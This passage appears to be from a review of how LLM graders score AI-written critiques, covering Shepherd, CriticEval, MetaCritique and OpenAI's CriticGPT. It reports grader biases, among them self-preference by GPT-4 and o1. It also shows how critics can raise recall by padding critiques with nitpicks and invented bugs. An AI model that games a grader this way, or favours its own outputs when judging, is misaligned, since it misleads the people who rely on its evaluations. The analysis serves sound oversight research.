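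One of Shepherd's test cases shows how a grader's mistakes affect its scores. The problem asks how many games a football team won if it played 22 and won 8 more than it lost. The correct answer is 15, but the answer under review was 22. A critique called that answer correct and then worked out a different wrong number, 14. GPT-4 gave the critique a 5, explaining that it had "clearly" said the answer was wrong. Because the critique had actually called the answer correct, it should have received a 2 on the grading scale. GPT-4 made this mistake even though it had the correct answer.

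The other case began with a request for papers in which two authors share a full name. The answer suggested searching for authors called Frank Frank, John John and William William. Only Shepherd objected that this answered a different question, and GPT-4 gave its critique a 2. SelFee and ChatGPT accepted the answer, and their critiques got 6 and 4.

Wang, Yu and colleagues call this a "knowledge barrier", although the example seems to need careful reading more than knowledge. Shepherd's critique partly deserved a low mark because it was also badly written. It was worded as if the person asking the question had written it, and its only comment on the answer was "not sure". GPT-4's clearer mistake was giving scores of 6 and 4 to critics that had missed the problem entirely.

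A grader without the correct answer has to work out for itself whether the answer under review is right. Its mark therefore depends on its own ability as well as on the critique. Suppose the grader judges a share g of answers correctly, the critic judges a share c correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. With only two possible verdicts, they will agree on a share

gc + (1 − g)(1 − c).

If the grader's accuracy, g, is 0.8, a critic that is right 90% of the time will agree with the grader on 74% of answers, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. A 30-point gap in accuracy becomes an 18-point gap in agreement. A perfect critic would agree on only 80% of answers, while a critic that made exactly the same mistakes as the grader would agree on all of them, despite being wrong about a fifth. Scoring by agreement can therefore rank a critic that is better than the grader below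 one that shares the grader's errors.

A grader that solves the problem first is more likely to notice an error in the answers it judges. In EnGRICH's comparisons of revised answers, GPT-5.5 must write its own answer before it judges the other two. If its own answer is wrong, however, it will judge the others against a mistake. Supplying the correct answer is safer, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends it so that the grader relies less on its own knowledge.

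Evidence from teaching also suggests that GPT-4 was a lenient and only moderately accurate grader. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Koutcheme and colleagues compared GPT-4's marks with experts' on feedback for 150 programming help requests. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.48 on whether the feedback found every problem, 0.40 on whether it avoided inventing any, and only 0.22 on whether it found at least one. GPT-4 was more favourable than the experts. When Koutcheme and colleagues then used GPT-4 to grade several models, including itself, it judged that 99% of its own feedback met all three criteria.

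### Length

Graders often give longer texts higher marks. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern when GPT-4.1 marked critiques of answers to questions about images. Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, gave the right verdict almost equally often (82.9% and 83.4%), but the smaller one's critiques averaged 8.2 out of 10 and the larger one's 6.9. Length may explain this difference. That wouldn't prove bias, because a longer critique may deserve a higher mark for covering more.

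A cleaner test of length bias is to add filler to a text and see whether the grader prefers the padded version. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with answers rather than critiques, using a score that is positive when the grader prefers the longer version. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used another measure on 21 graders and found no length bias above 0.011, but it warns that the result may not hold for other tasks. The two scales aren't comparable, so the difference between the papers' results may come from the tests rather than the graders.

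Hu and colleagues told their grader not to reward length. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests cutting the longer text to 120% of the shorter one's length. That seems risky for critiques, since the cut could remove the sentence that names the flaw. EnGRICH reports the average length of each critic's output alongside its quality scores, so readers can see whether the best critic also wrote the most.

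### A preference for its own work

In the study by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on 90 students' explanations of short code snippets, and nine teaching assistants wrote another 270 pieces of feedback. Three researchers and the model scored all the feedback. The model rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did. The researchers also preferred the model's feedback to the assistants' on average, so this bias didn't create the model's lead, but a study without human scorers might have exaggerated that lead.

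A grader may give its own work high marks because the work is good or because the grader is generous to everyone. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) accounts for both possibilities when it measures self-preference. It calculates how much more often a grader prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated graders. If people preferred a model's answers 50% of the time, a related grader 62% and the unrelated graders 55%, the self-preference would be 12 − 5 = 7 points.

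By this measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's answers by 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 6.7. The 5.3 is an average over five criteria, and the results for each criterion range from −6.2 to +12.4. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. These results are for answers, but critiques also have recognisable styles, so a similar bias may affect their grades.

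Hiding the writers' names from the grader helps with part of the problem. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports that labelling a text as the grader's own or as another's biases the judgement. However, an anonymous critique keeps its style, and a grader from the same model family may share the writer's blind spots. A grader from a different family is safer in both respects.

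### Position and repeated runs

Showing each pair in both orders reveals position bias, but it can leave many comparisons undecided. In *WARP* (2026), 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons between answers ended in ties when both orders were used. Some may have been genuine ties, so 46% is an upper limit on how often the order changed the model's choice. Shepherd's pairwise results are harder to interpret because the test description doesn't mention swapping the order.

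Recent graders seem much less sensitive to order. The three Anthropic models in *Reliability without Validity* had an average position bias of 0.020, and Kimi K2.5, an open model, had 0.004.

More reasoning may be part of the cause. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured the effect of position on moral verdicts. The effect went from −0.094 with reasoning off to +0.017 at the maximum setting for Claude Opus 5, and from −0.023 with no reasoning to zero at the high setting for GPT-5.5.

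Reasoning did less for consistency. The same study's figure for reproducibility, apparently the spread between repeated runs, fell from 0.153 to 0.104 for GPT-5.5 but only from 0.113 to 0.100 for Claude Opus 5. Models vary between runs because they choose each word partly at random. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and Hu and colleagues set it to 0, which removes most of it, though consistent marks can still be wrong.

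### What happened to GPT-4

Researchers can no longer rerun Shepherd's grading through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both GPT-4-turbo and gpt-4-0613, the version that graded Shepherd, with GPT-5.5 as the substitute for both. OpenAI had already shut down gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0125-preview on 26 March.

OpenAI will also shut down the later models used as graders. It will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, weeks after *PRIMEAPE* reported GPT-5's bias. GPT-4.1, which graded MM-CRITIC, and the remaining versions of GPT-4o will follow on 14 January 2027.

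The published scores are still a valid record of how GPT-4 graded the critiques, but nobody can fairly add a new critic to the list. The choice of grader can change scores a lot, as with Alpaca's critiques, which averaged 4.69 from GPT-4 and 2.82 from people. If GPT-5.5 gave a new critic 5.9 on Shepherd's scale, we couldn't tell whether that critic was better or worse than ChatGPT, which got 6.25 from GPT-4.

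Researchers can fix this by having one new grader mark all the critiques again, old and new, but only if the original researchers saved the texts. While both graders are still running, researchers can also have them mark the same critiques and measure the difference. OpenAI similarly advises its customers to compare the two models' outputs before switching. A grader with downloadable weights avoids the problem because anyone can keep a copy.

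Sometimes the grader changes without a visible sign. Make, a company that sells automation software, told customers in its notice *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that existing workflows might still display the name of a retired GPT-4 model while GPT-4.1 processed the requests. A researcher using such a workflow could report GPT-4.1's marks as GPT-4's.

### How much better are the replacements?

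Recent papers have moved to stronger graders, such as Claude Opus 5 in AesCanvas (August 2026) and GPT-5.5 in EnGRICH (October 2026). Stronger models should be better at the part of grading that involves solving the problem, and there is some evidence of this. *Reliability without Validity* tested graders on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.875, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.782. On MT-Bench, where chat answers are graded against human preference, the two models were almost level, at 0.489 and 0.484, so greater ability apparently helped very little there.

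Some new models don't grade hard items well. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.467 on JudgeBench, although the average doesn't show how well GPT-5.4, the newest, did.

Direct evidence about critiques is thinner. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and two people rate critiques of 100 images by five models.

| Critic | People | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 4.5 |
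| GPT-5.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| ArtiMuse | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on AesCanvas | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ArtQuant | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The absolute scores from people and Claude aren't strictly comparable. People judged whether each critique was strong or weak relative to the others on four criteria, and its score was 1 plus the number of strengths, while Claude's score is its overall mark. Both sets of scores clearly separate the two general models from the three specialised ones, but they disagree about which general model is better. With only two human raters and a gap of 0.2, the human ranking of those two could easily be chance.

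GPT-5.2's average score of 5.0 is a more practical problem, because a model that wrote better critiques would have almost no room to score higher. For an average to round to 5.0 on a five-point scale, at least 95 of the 100 critiques must have received full marks. People found weaknesses in many of those critiques, at least relative to the others.

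## Giving the grader a reference critique or a known error

A reference critique or a short description of a known error lets the grader compare two texts, instead of having to find the flaws in an answer and then decide whether the critique named them. This helps most when a critique leaves something out. If a critique objects to a particular step, the grader can check that step. But a critique that praises a bad answer doesn't identify a step to check, and a grader that is no better than the critic at finding errors will probably agree with it.

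In one CriticEval item, a user asks for cool music from the 1920s, and the answer names "King of the Jazz Band" and "In the Mood". The reference critique points out that "In the Mood" dates from 1939 and that the other title isn't recognisable. Qwen-72B-Chat's critique accepted both titles and suggested adding more background on the music. GPT-4, with the reference in its prompt, gave that critique 2 out of 10. It also complained that the critique wouldn't improve "the translation's accuracy", which was a mistake because the item doesn't involve translation.

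Lan and colleagues also present a critique that GPT-4 scored 8 without a reference critique and 2 with one. A user had wanted a recipe for Koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and the answer listed onions, carrots and cabbage and then repeated itself. The whole critique was "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided."

The researchers treat the 2 as the right mark, but the reference didn't supply any missing knowledge. Without it, GPT-4 still explained what Koldskål is and noted that the answer had failed to give a recipe. The reference changed the standard of completeness by listing four problems and suggesting repairs. The one-line critique is fine for a cook who only needs to know whether to trust the recipe.

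### Whether the grader uses the reference

Simply adding a reference to the prompt doesn't help much. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-4o, which is stronger than all 11, wrote the references. The table shows how often the models agreed with people, averaged over five datasets.

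| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| The grader writes its own reference first | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's reference, little advice on using it | 74.0% |
| Improved prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o's reference, with instructions for using it | 79.1% |

Graders with the reference and the instructions also agreed with each other on 81.4% of choices, compared with 76.6% for graders with no reference. These results are for grading answers, and one of the instructions, to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, would be harmful for grading critiques. It makes sense for a chat answer that should be brief, but a critique that found a real flaw missing from the reference would lose marks for it.

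A grader may also ignore a reference it disagrees with. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had models mark answers to factual questions against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A grader that followed the reference would accept any answer that matched it. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the original references 98.5% of the time but the randomly swapped ones only 49.8% of the time. It could have scored 50% by calling every answer incorrect.

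Lee and colleagues describe this as a problem for all the graders they tested, but their results suggest it is becoming less serious. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on the science questions, but its thinking version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%.

If a reference critique contains a mistake, an older grader may overrule it without reporting it, while a newer one will probably repeat the mistake. Accurate references therefore matter more as graders improve.

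### How CriticEval made its references

GPT-4-turbo had the correct answers when it drafted CriticEval's reference critiques for mathematics and code. For chat and factual questions, the researchers urged the people revising its drafts to check claims on the internet. Supervisors then inspected 5% of the work and sent it back if they found too many errors.

Lan and colleagues say they did not have people write the references from scratch because annotators in a trial overlooked some obvious or severe problems. Human-written references would also have cost about $28,900 at the $8 per critique that the Shepherd researchers paid.

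Revising drafts was much cheaper, at about $304 for the roughly 400 critiques in each task. At the stated wage of $5.69 an hour, this pays for 53 hours of work, or eight minutes per critique. Three annotators and a supervisor shared that time, so each had about two minutes per critique. That is enough to fix a clear mistake in a short critique, but it seems very little for checking a critique of a program.

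The revision rate was 25% for feedback on single answers, 35% for comparisons and 48% for corrected answers. If these are the shares of drafts that annotators changed, about three quarters of the references for single-answer feedback are unedited GPT-4-turbo output. The researchers acknowledge that the drafts inevitably influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat.

Giving every reference critique a score of 8 out of 10 provides the grader with a consistent point of comparison. But it's easier for a critique to get an 8 when the reference is poor, so two critiques with the same score on different items aren't necessarily equally good.

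### How closely GPT-4's marks match people's

To test the grading, Lan and colleagues had three people mark critiques by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two small models trained as critics. Four models marked the same kind of critiques with and without the reference critiques. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the models' marks and the human marks, multiplied by 100.

| Grader | Without references | With references | Gain |
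|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 47.26 | 66.18 | 18.92 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 22.35 | 38.97 | 16.62 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 19.88 | 36.88 | 17.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.38 | 17.28 | 0.90 |

People averaged 79.03, so the references closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4-turbo and people. They barely helped GPT-3.5-turbo, which suggests that comparing two critiques takes some skill too. The choice of grader mattered at least as much as the reference, since GPT-4-turbo without references agreed with people more than any of the other three graders did with references.

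These are overall figures, and agreement may vary a lot by task. Averaged over all the models tested, the correlation was 23.06 for critiques of mathematics and code but only 3.12 for critiques of translations, summaries, chat and the other language tasks. GPT-4-turbo must have done much better than average, but the published tables don't split its result by task.

A further test covered corrected answers and written comparisons. Three people marked 450 outputs from five models, and GPT-4-turbo marked them with references.

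| Marks from | Corrections | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 87.04 | 76.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo with references | 82.10 | 70.27 |

GPT-4-turbo comes close to the human figures here, but the test had no version without references, so we can't tell how much the references contributed. The choice of models may also have made the corrections easier to rank. In the main results, ChatGLM3-6B averages 5.09 for its corrections, while the other four models average between 7.20 and 7.55. A grader could get a fair correlation just by recognising that ChatGLM3-6B's corrections were usually worse.

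Lan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 favoured long critiques. They plotted each model's average mark against the average number of different words or word pieces in its critiques and saw almost no relationship. They credit the short, precise references for this.

The check is weak because the plot shows each model as a single dot. GPT-4 could prefer the longer of two critiques by the same model, and the plot wouldn't show it. The effect of a preference for length could also cancel out if some weak models wrote long critiques. And there is no second plot for grading without references, so we can't tell whether the references made the difference.

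### One model in four roles

In CriticEval, GPT-4 models helped people rate the answers, drafted the reference critiques and graded the critiques being tested. GPT-4-turbo also ranked first. GPT-4 may have given some critiques high marks because they resembled its own.

GPT-4-turbo's critiques are likely to resemble the references closely, because it also drafted the references for the same answers. On the language tasks, it had no answer key for either job. Its feedback on those tasks averaged 8.09, slightly above the 8 assigned to the references.

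The most worrying evidence comes from comparisons with people and with GLM-4, a Chinese model in the paper's appendix. Human annotators wrote critiques for the test set, and GPT-4 graded those too.

| Critic | Ratings: correlation with human ratings | GPT-4's mark for feedback | Accuracy when comparing two answers | GPT-4's mark for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 63.5 | 7.84 | 57.3 | 7.89 |
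| GLM-4 | 69.4 | 7.49 | 58.0 | 6.80 |
| People | 67.7 | 5.61 | 60.7 | 5.22 |

GPT-4-turbo ranks last of the three on both objective measures but first on both of the scores GPT-4 gave. People's ratings and preferences were slightly better than GPT-4-turbo's, but their written critiques scored more than two points lower.

An innocent explanation is that this kind of grading marks down brief critiques, as the Koldskål case shows. Lan and colleagues read the human critiques and found them brief and general, and sometimes lacking in specialist knowledge. A person may well choose the right answer but explain it in one vague line.

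The researchers go further and say that people's critiques contained significantly fewer mistakes than GPT-4-turbo's, but their figures don't establish this. False objections to correct content made up 11% of the faults in human feedback and 16% of those in GPT-4-turbo's. The percentages for each critic add up to 100, so they are shares of that critic's faults and don't show how many faults there were. If the human feedback had 1.5 times as many faults in total, it would contain slightly more false objections than GPT-4-turbo's.

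The scores for corrections don't fit the worry so well, because GPT-4 didn't rate GPT-4-turbo highest. It gave GPT-4-turbo's corrected answers an average of 7.69, compared with 8.10 for GLM-4's and 8.21 for those of Qwen-Max, another Chinese model. Annotators also revised the drafts of corrections most, which would leave those references less like GPT-4-turbo's own work, though one case isn't enough to show that this explains the scores.

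The paper's reliability tests address only part of the worry. The test with and without references is useful because the people in it gave their own marks instead of adjusting GPT-4's. It shows that GPT-4's marks follow human opinion to a fair extent. But the correlation could easily stay high even if GPT-4 gave one critic extra points. If people already thought GPT-4's critiques were mostly the best, adding a point to each of them would barely change the order. The test on 450 outputs can't detect such a bonus, because none of the five models was a GPT-4 model.

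Another test checked whether critiques with higher marks led to better corrections. Two models revised wrong answers to mathematics and coding problems using critiques from three sources, and the revisions were checked against an answer key.

| Source of the critiques | GPT-4's mark on mathematics and code | InternLM2-20B's revisions that passed | Llama2-70B's revisions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
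| Llama2-70B | 2.24 | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 5.01 | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| The references | 8 (fixed) | 50.5% | 42.3% |

(The 5.01 comes from the task-by-task results. The paper's table for this test has 7.53, which is GPT-4-turbo's average.)

The order is the same in every column, and GPT-4 was not used to calculate the pass rates. But GPT-4-turbo had the correct answers when it drafted the references, so some of the large jump in the last row may come from hints about the solution. GPT-4-turbo's own test critiques weren't among the sources, so these results don't support its first place either.

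The best independent evidence for GPT-4-turbo is that 69.67% of its own corrections to mathematics and code passed, the highest rate of any model tested. It was clearly a strong model, but it leads GLM-4 in written feedback by only 0.35 points, a difference that could easily come from the grading. The researchers could check this with their existing data by calculating the average gap between GPT-4's marks and the human marks for each of the four critics in the first test. A larger gap for GPT-4's own critiques would suggest favouritism.

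### Planting bugs for CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues avoided most of this circularity by using human graders and human-made errors. Their contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. Graders later used these descriptions to know what to look for.

The contractors also had to make the bugs hard to find. They ran a critic on the altered code and checked that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they noticed that it made the bugs subtler.

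In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and described them. To collect training data, each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three, and the fourth, the "gold critique", came from the contractor's own bug descriptions. According to the paper, someone who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique caught it.

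That person is less reliable about the gold critique. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so nobody rated their own work in the final evaluation. Despite this tendency, contractors sometimes said that a model's critique was more helpful or more comprehensive than their own. A scoring system that treated the gold critique as perfect would have missed these cases.

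The final evaluation also used natural bugs, which came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored low and whose problems the rater had clearly described. For both sets of bugs, graders saw the bug description but not who or what had written each critique.

### Six questions and how well graders agreed

Graders answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | 1 means | 7 means |
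|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the bug described? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

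For the first five questions, a score of 4 means "I'm unsure". The score on the known-bug question therefore measures how certain the grader is that the critique found the bug, not how much of it the critique found. The scores for nitpicks and fake problems don't measure how many there are, so a critique with one invented bug and a critique with six can both get a 7.

Graders agreed more on the known-bug question than on the others, and their overall preferences matched more often when the code had a planted bug and a description of it. The bugs themselves may explain some of the closer match in preferences, since planted bugs were more severe on average and a severe bug gives people a clearer reason to prefer one critique. The experiment changed the code and the description together, so it can't separate their effects.

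Disagreement over code without a known bug also seems to have affected training. Critics trained only on comparisons of unaltered code were much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human preferences produced a poor reward model, the model that predicts human ratings during training. The bug-finding result is less certain than their human results because it came from an automated version of the evaluation, with GPT-4 as the grader.

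### Preferred over human critiques

On natural bugs, graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. The human critics were paid contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and the researchers say better human reviewers surely exist.

The published range for this figure, 60.5% to 65.1%, is a 69% interval. The more usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 58% to 67%, which is still clearly above half. CriticGPT also beat ChatGPT's critiques 62.7% of the time. The two results are easy to confuse, but the 63% that OpenAI reports refers only to the comparison with ChatGPT.

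On planted bugs, graders preferred the model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Some of that larger lead may come from CriticGPT's training data, most of which also had planted bugs.

The separate questions revealed that CriticGPT's critiques contained nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than human critiques did, which a preference rate alone would not show. Graders still preferred CriticGPT's critiques overall. They apparently thought the extra real problems CriticGPT found were worth the false alarms, but a programmer who had to investigate every one might disagree.

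### Catching bugs and inventing them

The known-bug question resembles recall, because the score depends only on whether the critique includes the bug. The easiest way to score well is therefore to make more comments. If each comment independently has a 20% chance of naming the planted bug and a 15% chance of describing a problem that doesn't exist, going from one comment to ten raises the chance of naming the bug from 20% to about 89%, but it also raises the expected number of invented problems from 0.15 to 1.5.

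| Comments | Chance of catching the bug | Chance of at least one invention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 56% |
| 10 | 89% | 80% |

The critic judges code no better in the last row than in the first. Real comments aren't independent, but McAleese and colleagues also found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and that models that invented more bugs caught more real ones.

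One of CriticGPT's critiques shows how this happens. The code was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that an attacker could get around this check with a similarly named folder. It also flagged read-only file access as a possible security risk. A grader that checks only whether the critique found the real flaw would pass it, no matter how many such complaints it included.

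The researchers built a search method to control the trade-off. It makes the critic quote a piece of the code and comment on it, tries several continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest

reward model's score + k × number of quoted passages.

A higher k gives longer critiques that catch more problems but also make more false claims. Across four settings, CriticGPT quoted an average of two to five passages per critique. Plotting comprehensiveness against false claims for each setting gives a curve, and one critic is clearly better than another only if it lies beyond the other's curve. People working with CriticGPT got beyond the curve for models alone, with fewer false claims at a similar level of comprehensiveness. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added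 their own.

The curve doesn't say which setting is best. McAleese and colleagues wanted to know which would help people most when they rate answers for training, but finding out would have meant a full round of data collection and training for each setting, which they couldn't afford. (In a smaller experiment with competition code, critiques didn't significantly help people pick the working program.)

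Trębacz and colleagues later chose a setting for OpenAI's code reviewer that gave somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. They also plotted recall and false alarms for different instructions to the reviewer, from reporting only critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex with access to the whole codebase did better than GPT-5 on both measures. Recall alone would not have been enough to show this improvement, because a reviewer can also raise its recall by simply writing more.

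### Bugs that nobody planted or wrote down

Planted bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than the mistakes models make by themselves. The contractors had picked them partly because a critic had missed them. That critic was often ChatGPT and often an early CriticGPT, so the test may be harder on whichever of the two the contractors had used.

Training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT, without the search method, to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, where its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. A test that used only planted bugs would therefore have overstated its progress.

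The natural bugs weren't a fair sample either, because a person had already caught each one, so the set contained none of the bugs that people overlook. Both sets also favour errors that someone can point out in one place. OpenAI notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, and a short bug description would be a poor reference for those.

Human reviewers overlook many problems. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. A grader using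 the first reviewer's opinion as its reference would have counted each real problem that CriticGPT found as invented.

Trębacz and colleagues had this difficulty when they tested whether their reviewer improved with more computing time. Their test set consisted of problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They could use it to measure how many of those problems the new reviewer found again, but somebody had to check whether any new findings from the extra time were real.

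CriticEval's grader has more freedom, since it can give credit for points that the reference omits. In the translation item about the clarinet, GPT-4 found that one version had also translated "jazz idioms" loosely, which the reference doesn't mention. But it had to judge that point as if it had no reference. A sensible compromise is to use the reference only to check whether a critique found the known flaws, and to have someone verify the critique's other objections before counting them for or against it.

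## Scoring a critique claim by claim

Claim-by-claim scoring splits a critique into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own, then judges each claim and counts the results. A mark out of 10 instead requires the grader to weigh everything in the critique at once. If two graders disagree about a claim-by-claim score, they can find exactly which claims they judged differently. The score is still partly subjective, because a model usually splits, checks and matches the claims.

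### MetaCritique

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a claim-based score called MetaCritique. GPT-4 first writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review, which serve as references. It then splits the reference critique and the critique being scored into claims, which the paper calls "atomic information units". Finally, it writes out its reasoning about each claim and then makes a true-or-false judgement.

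To measure precision, GPT-4 checks whether each claim in the critique is true, using the question, the answer under review and its own reference answer. Its instructions are to treat the question as always right, the reference answer as occasionally wrong and the answer under review as the least reliable. To measure recall, GPT-4 checks whether the critique states or logically implies each claim in the reference critique.

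precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique

recall = reference claims the critique covers / all reference claims

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as it is for verdicts. A critic is not penalized for finding a real flaw that is missing from the reference, because the claim is true and so counts towards precision.

Suppose the reference critique of the pens answer contains three claims: the answer is wrong; 4 × 2 is 8, not 6; and the pens cost £8.

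| Critique | Its claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The answer is wrong (true); 4 × 2 is 8 (true) | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| B | The answer is wrong (true); there are only 3 packs (false) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| C | 4 × 2 should be 8 (true); the answer is correct (false) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |

Critique A scores highest, as it should, but B and C tie even though C finds the real mistake and B invents one. Matching claims also takes judgement, even in this small example. Critique A never mentions that the pens cost £8, but this follows from 4 × 2 being 8, since the multiplication is the last step. A grader who accepts that inference would give A full marks.

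Sun and colleagues' worked example has a similar problem. A puzzle states that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and asks which one is injured. The answer under review wrongly chose Kevin. A critique by Vicuna-33B, a small chatbot model, called that answer correct and asked for a clearer explanation. GPT-4 judged five of the critique's seven claims true and found that it covered two of the five reference claims, which gives an F1 of 20/39, or 0.51. (The paper prints 10/39, but that doesn't fit its formula.) The critique got about half marks despite endorsing a wrong answer, partly because it made true remarks, such as that Nick is injured and confined to bed.

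### How accurate are the small judgements?

To test MetaCritique, Sun and colleagues took 100 flawed answers from the Shepherd data, covering question answering, reasoning, summaries and whether one statement follows from another. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by models. Two postgraduate students labelled every claim, and a third reviewed their labels. The table shows how often GPT-4 and others agreed with the reviewed labels. The last row is calculated from the published shares of each label.

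| Judge | Is the claim true? Human critiques | Is the claim true? Model critiques | Is the reference claim covered? Human critiques | Is the reference claim covered? Model critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Another student | 90% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.9% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Always the commoner label | 87.6% | 71.9% | 51.3% | 53.3% |

GPT-4 is about level with the other student, who labelled only 100 randomly chosen claims, so the student's figures could easily be off by six or seven points. GPT-4's 89.1% in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because people rarely make false claims in their critiques. Calling every claim true would score 87.6%, only five fewer correct labels across the 331 claims in human critiques. GPT-3.5 scored below that baseline. In the other three columns, GPT-4 is far above the baseline in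 the last row, so its labels there clearly depended on the content of the claims.

GPT-4 was more accurate at judging whether claims were true when it had a reference answer. Without one, it had to work out the answer and judge the claim in one step, and its accuracy fell to 86.4% for human critiques and 81.5% for model critiques.

With an error rate of 12 or 13%, GPT-4 makes about two mistakes per critique, since the model-written critiques average 8.1 claims and their references 7.0. Some of these mistakes cancel out, for example when GPT-4 accepts one false claim and rejects one true one.

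### The gold scores and their problem

Sun and colleagues then applied the same formulas to the students' labels and called the results gold scores. They used Spearman correlation to compare several automatic scores with the gold F1. One of these was a single mark from 1 to 7 that GPT-4 gave without using claims.

| Score | Human critiques | Model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark from GPT-4 | 0.503 | 0.379 |
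| Claim precision, GPT-4 | 0.283 | 0.681 |
| Claim recall, GPT-4 | 0.837 | 0.830 |
| Claim F1, GPT-4 | 0.836 | 0.899 |
| Claim F1, two WizardLM models | 0.745 | 0.690 |

Counting claims wins by a wide margin in this comparison. Even WizardLM, a family of much weaker open models, does better by counting claims than GPT-4 does by giving an overall mark. But the comparison may exaggerate the advantage, because the students who produced the gold scores followed MetaCritique's own procedure. They worked from GPT-4's reference answers, reference critiques and lists of claims, and replaced GPT-4 only in the last step. If a reference critique missed the worst flaw in an answer, both the gold score and the automatic score would overlook it.

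The correlations therefore show that GPT-4 can fill in this form much as a person would, but not that the form measures what makes a critique good. GPT-4's overall mark had to match the result of a formula it wasn't asked to apply. A grader that sensibly marked critique C above critique B would have a lower correlation with the gold scores, which tie the two.

Other students gave GPT-4's reference critiques and claim lists average ratings between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 7. That is some reassurance, though people can approve of a reference critique that they would have written quite differently. People's overall marks for the critiques being scored, given without seeing the claims, would be a better gold standard.

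GPT-4's scores can also correlate highly with people's scores and still be more lenient. Human-written critiques covered 51% of the reference claims on average when people did the matching. The paper's leaderboard, which used GPT-4 for the matching, lists 61% for human annotators from the same source. If both figures are for the same critiques, GPT-4 credited many claims that people thought were missing.

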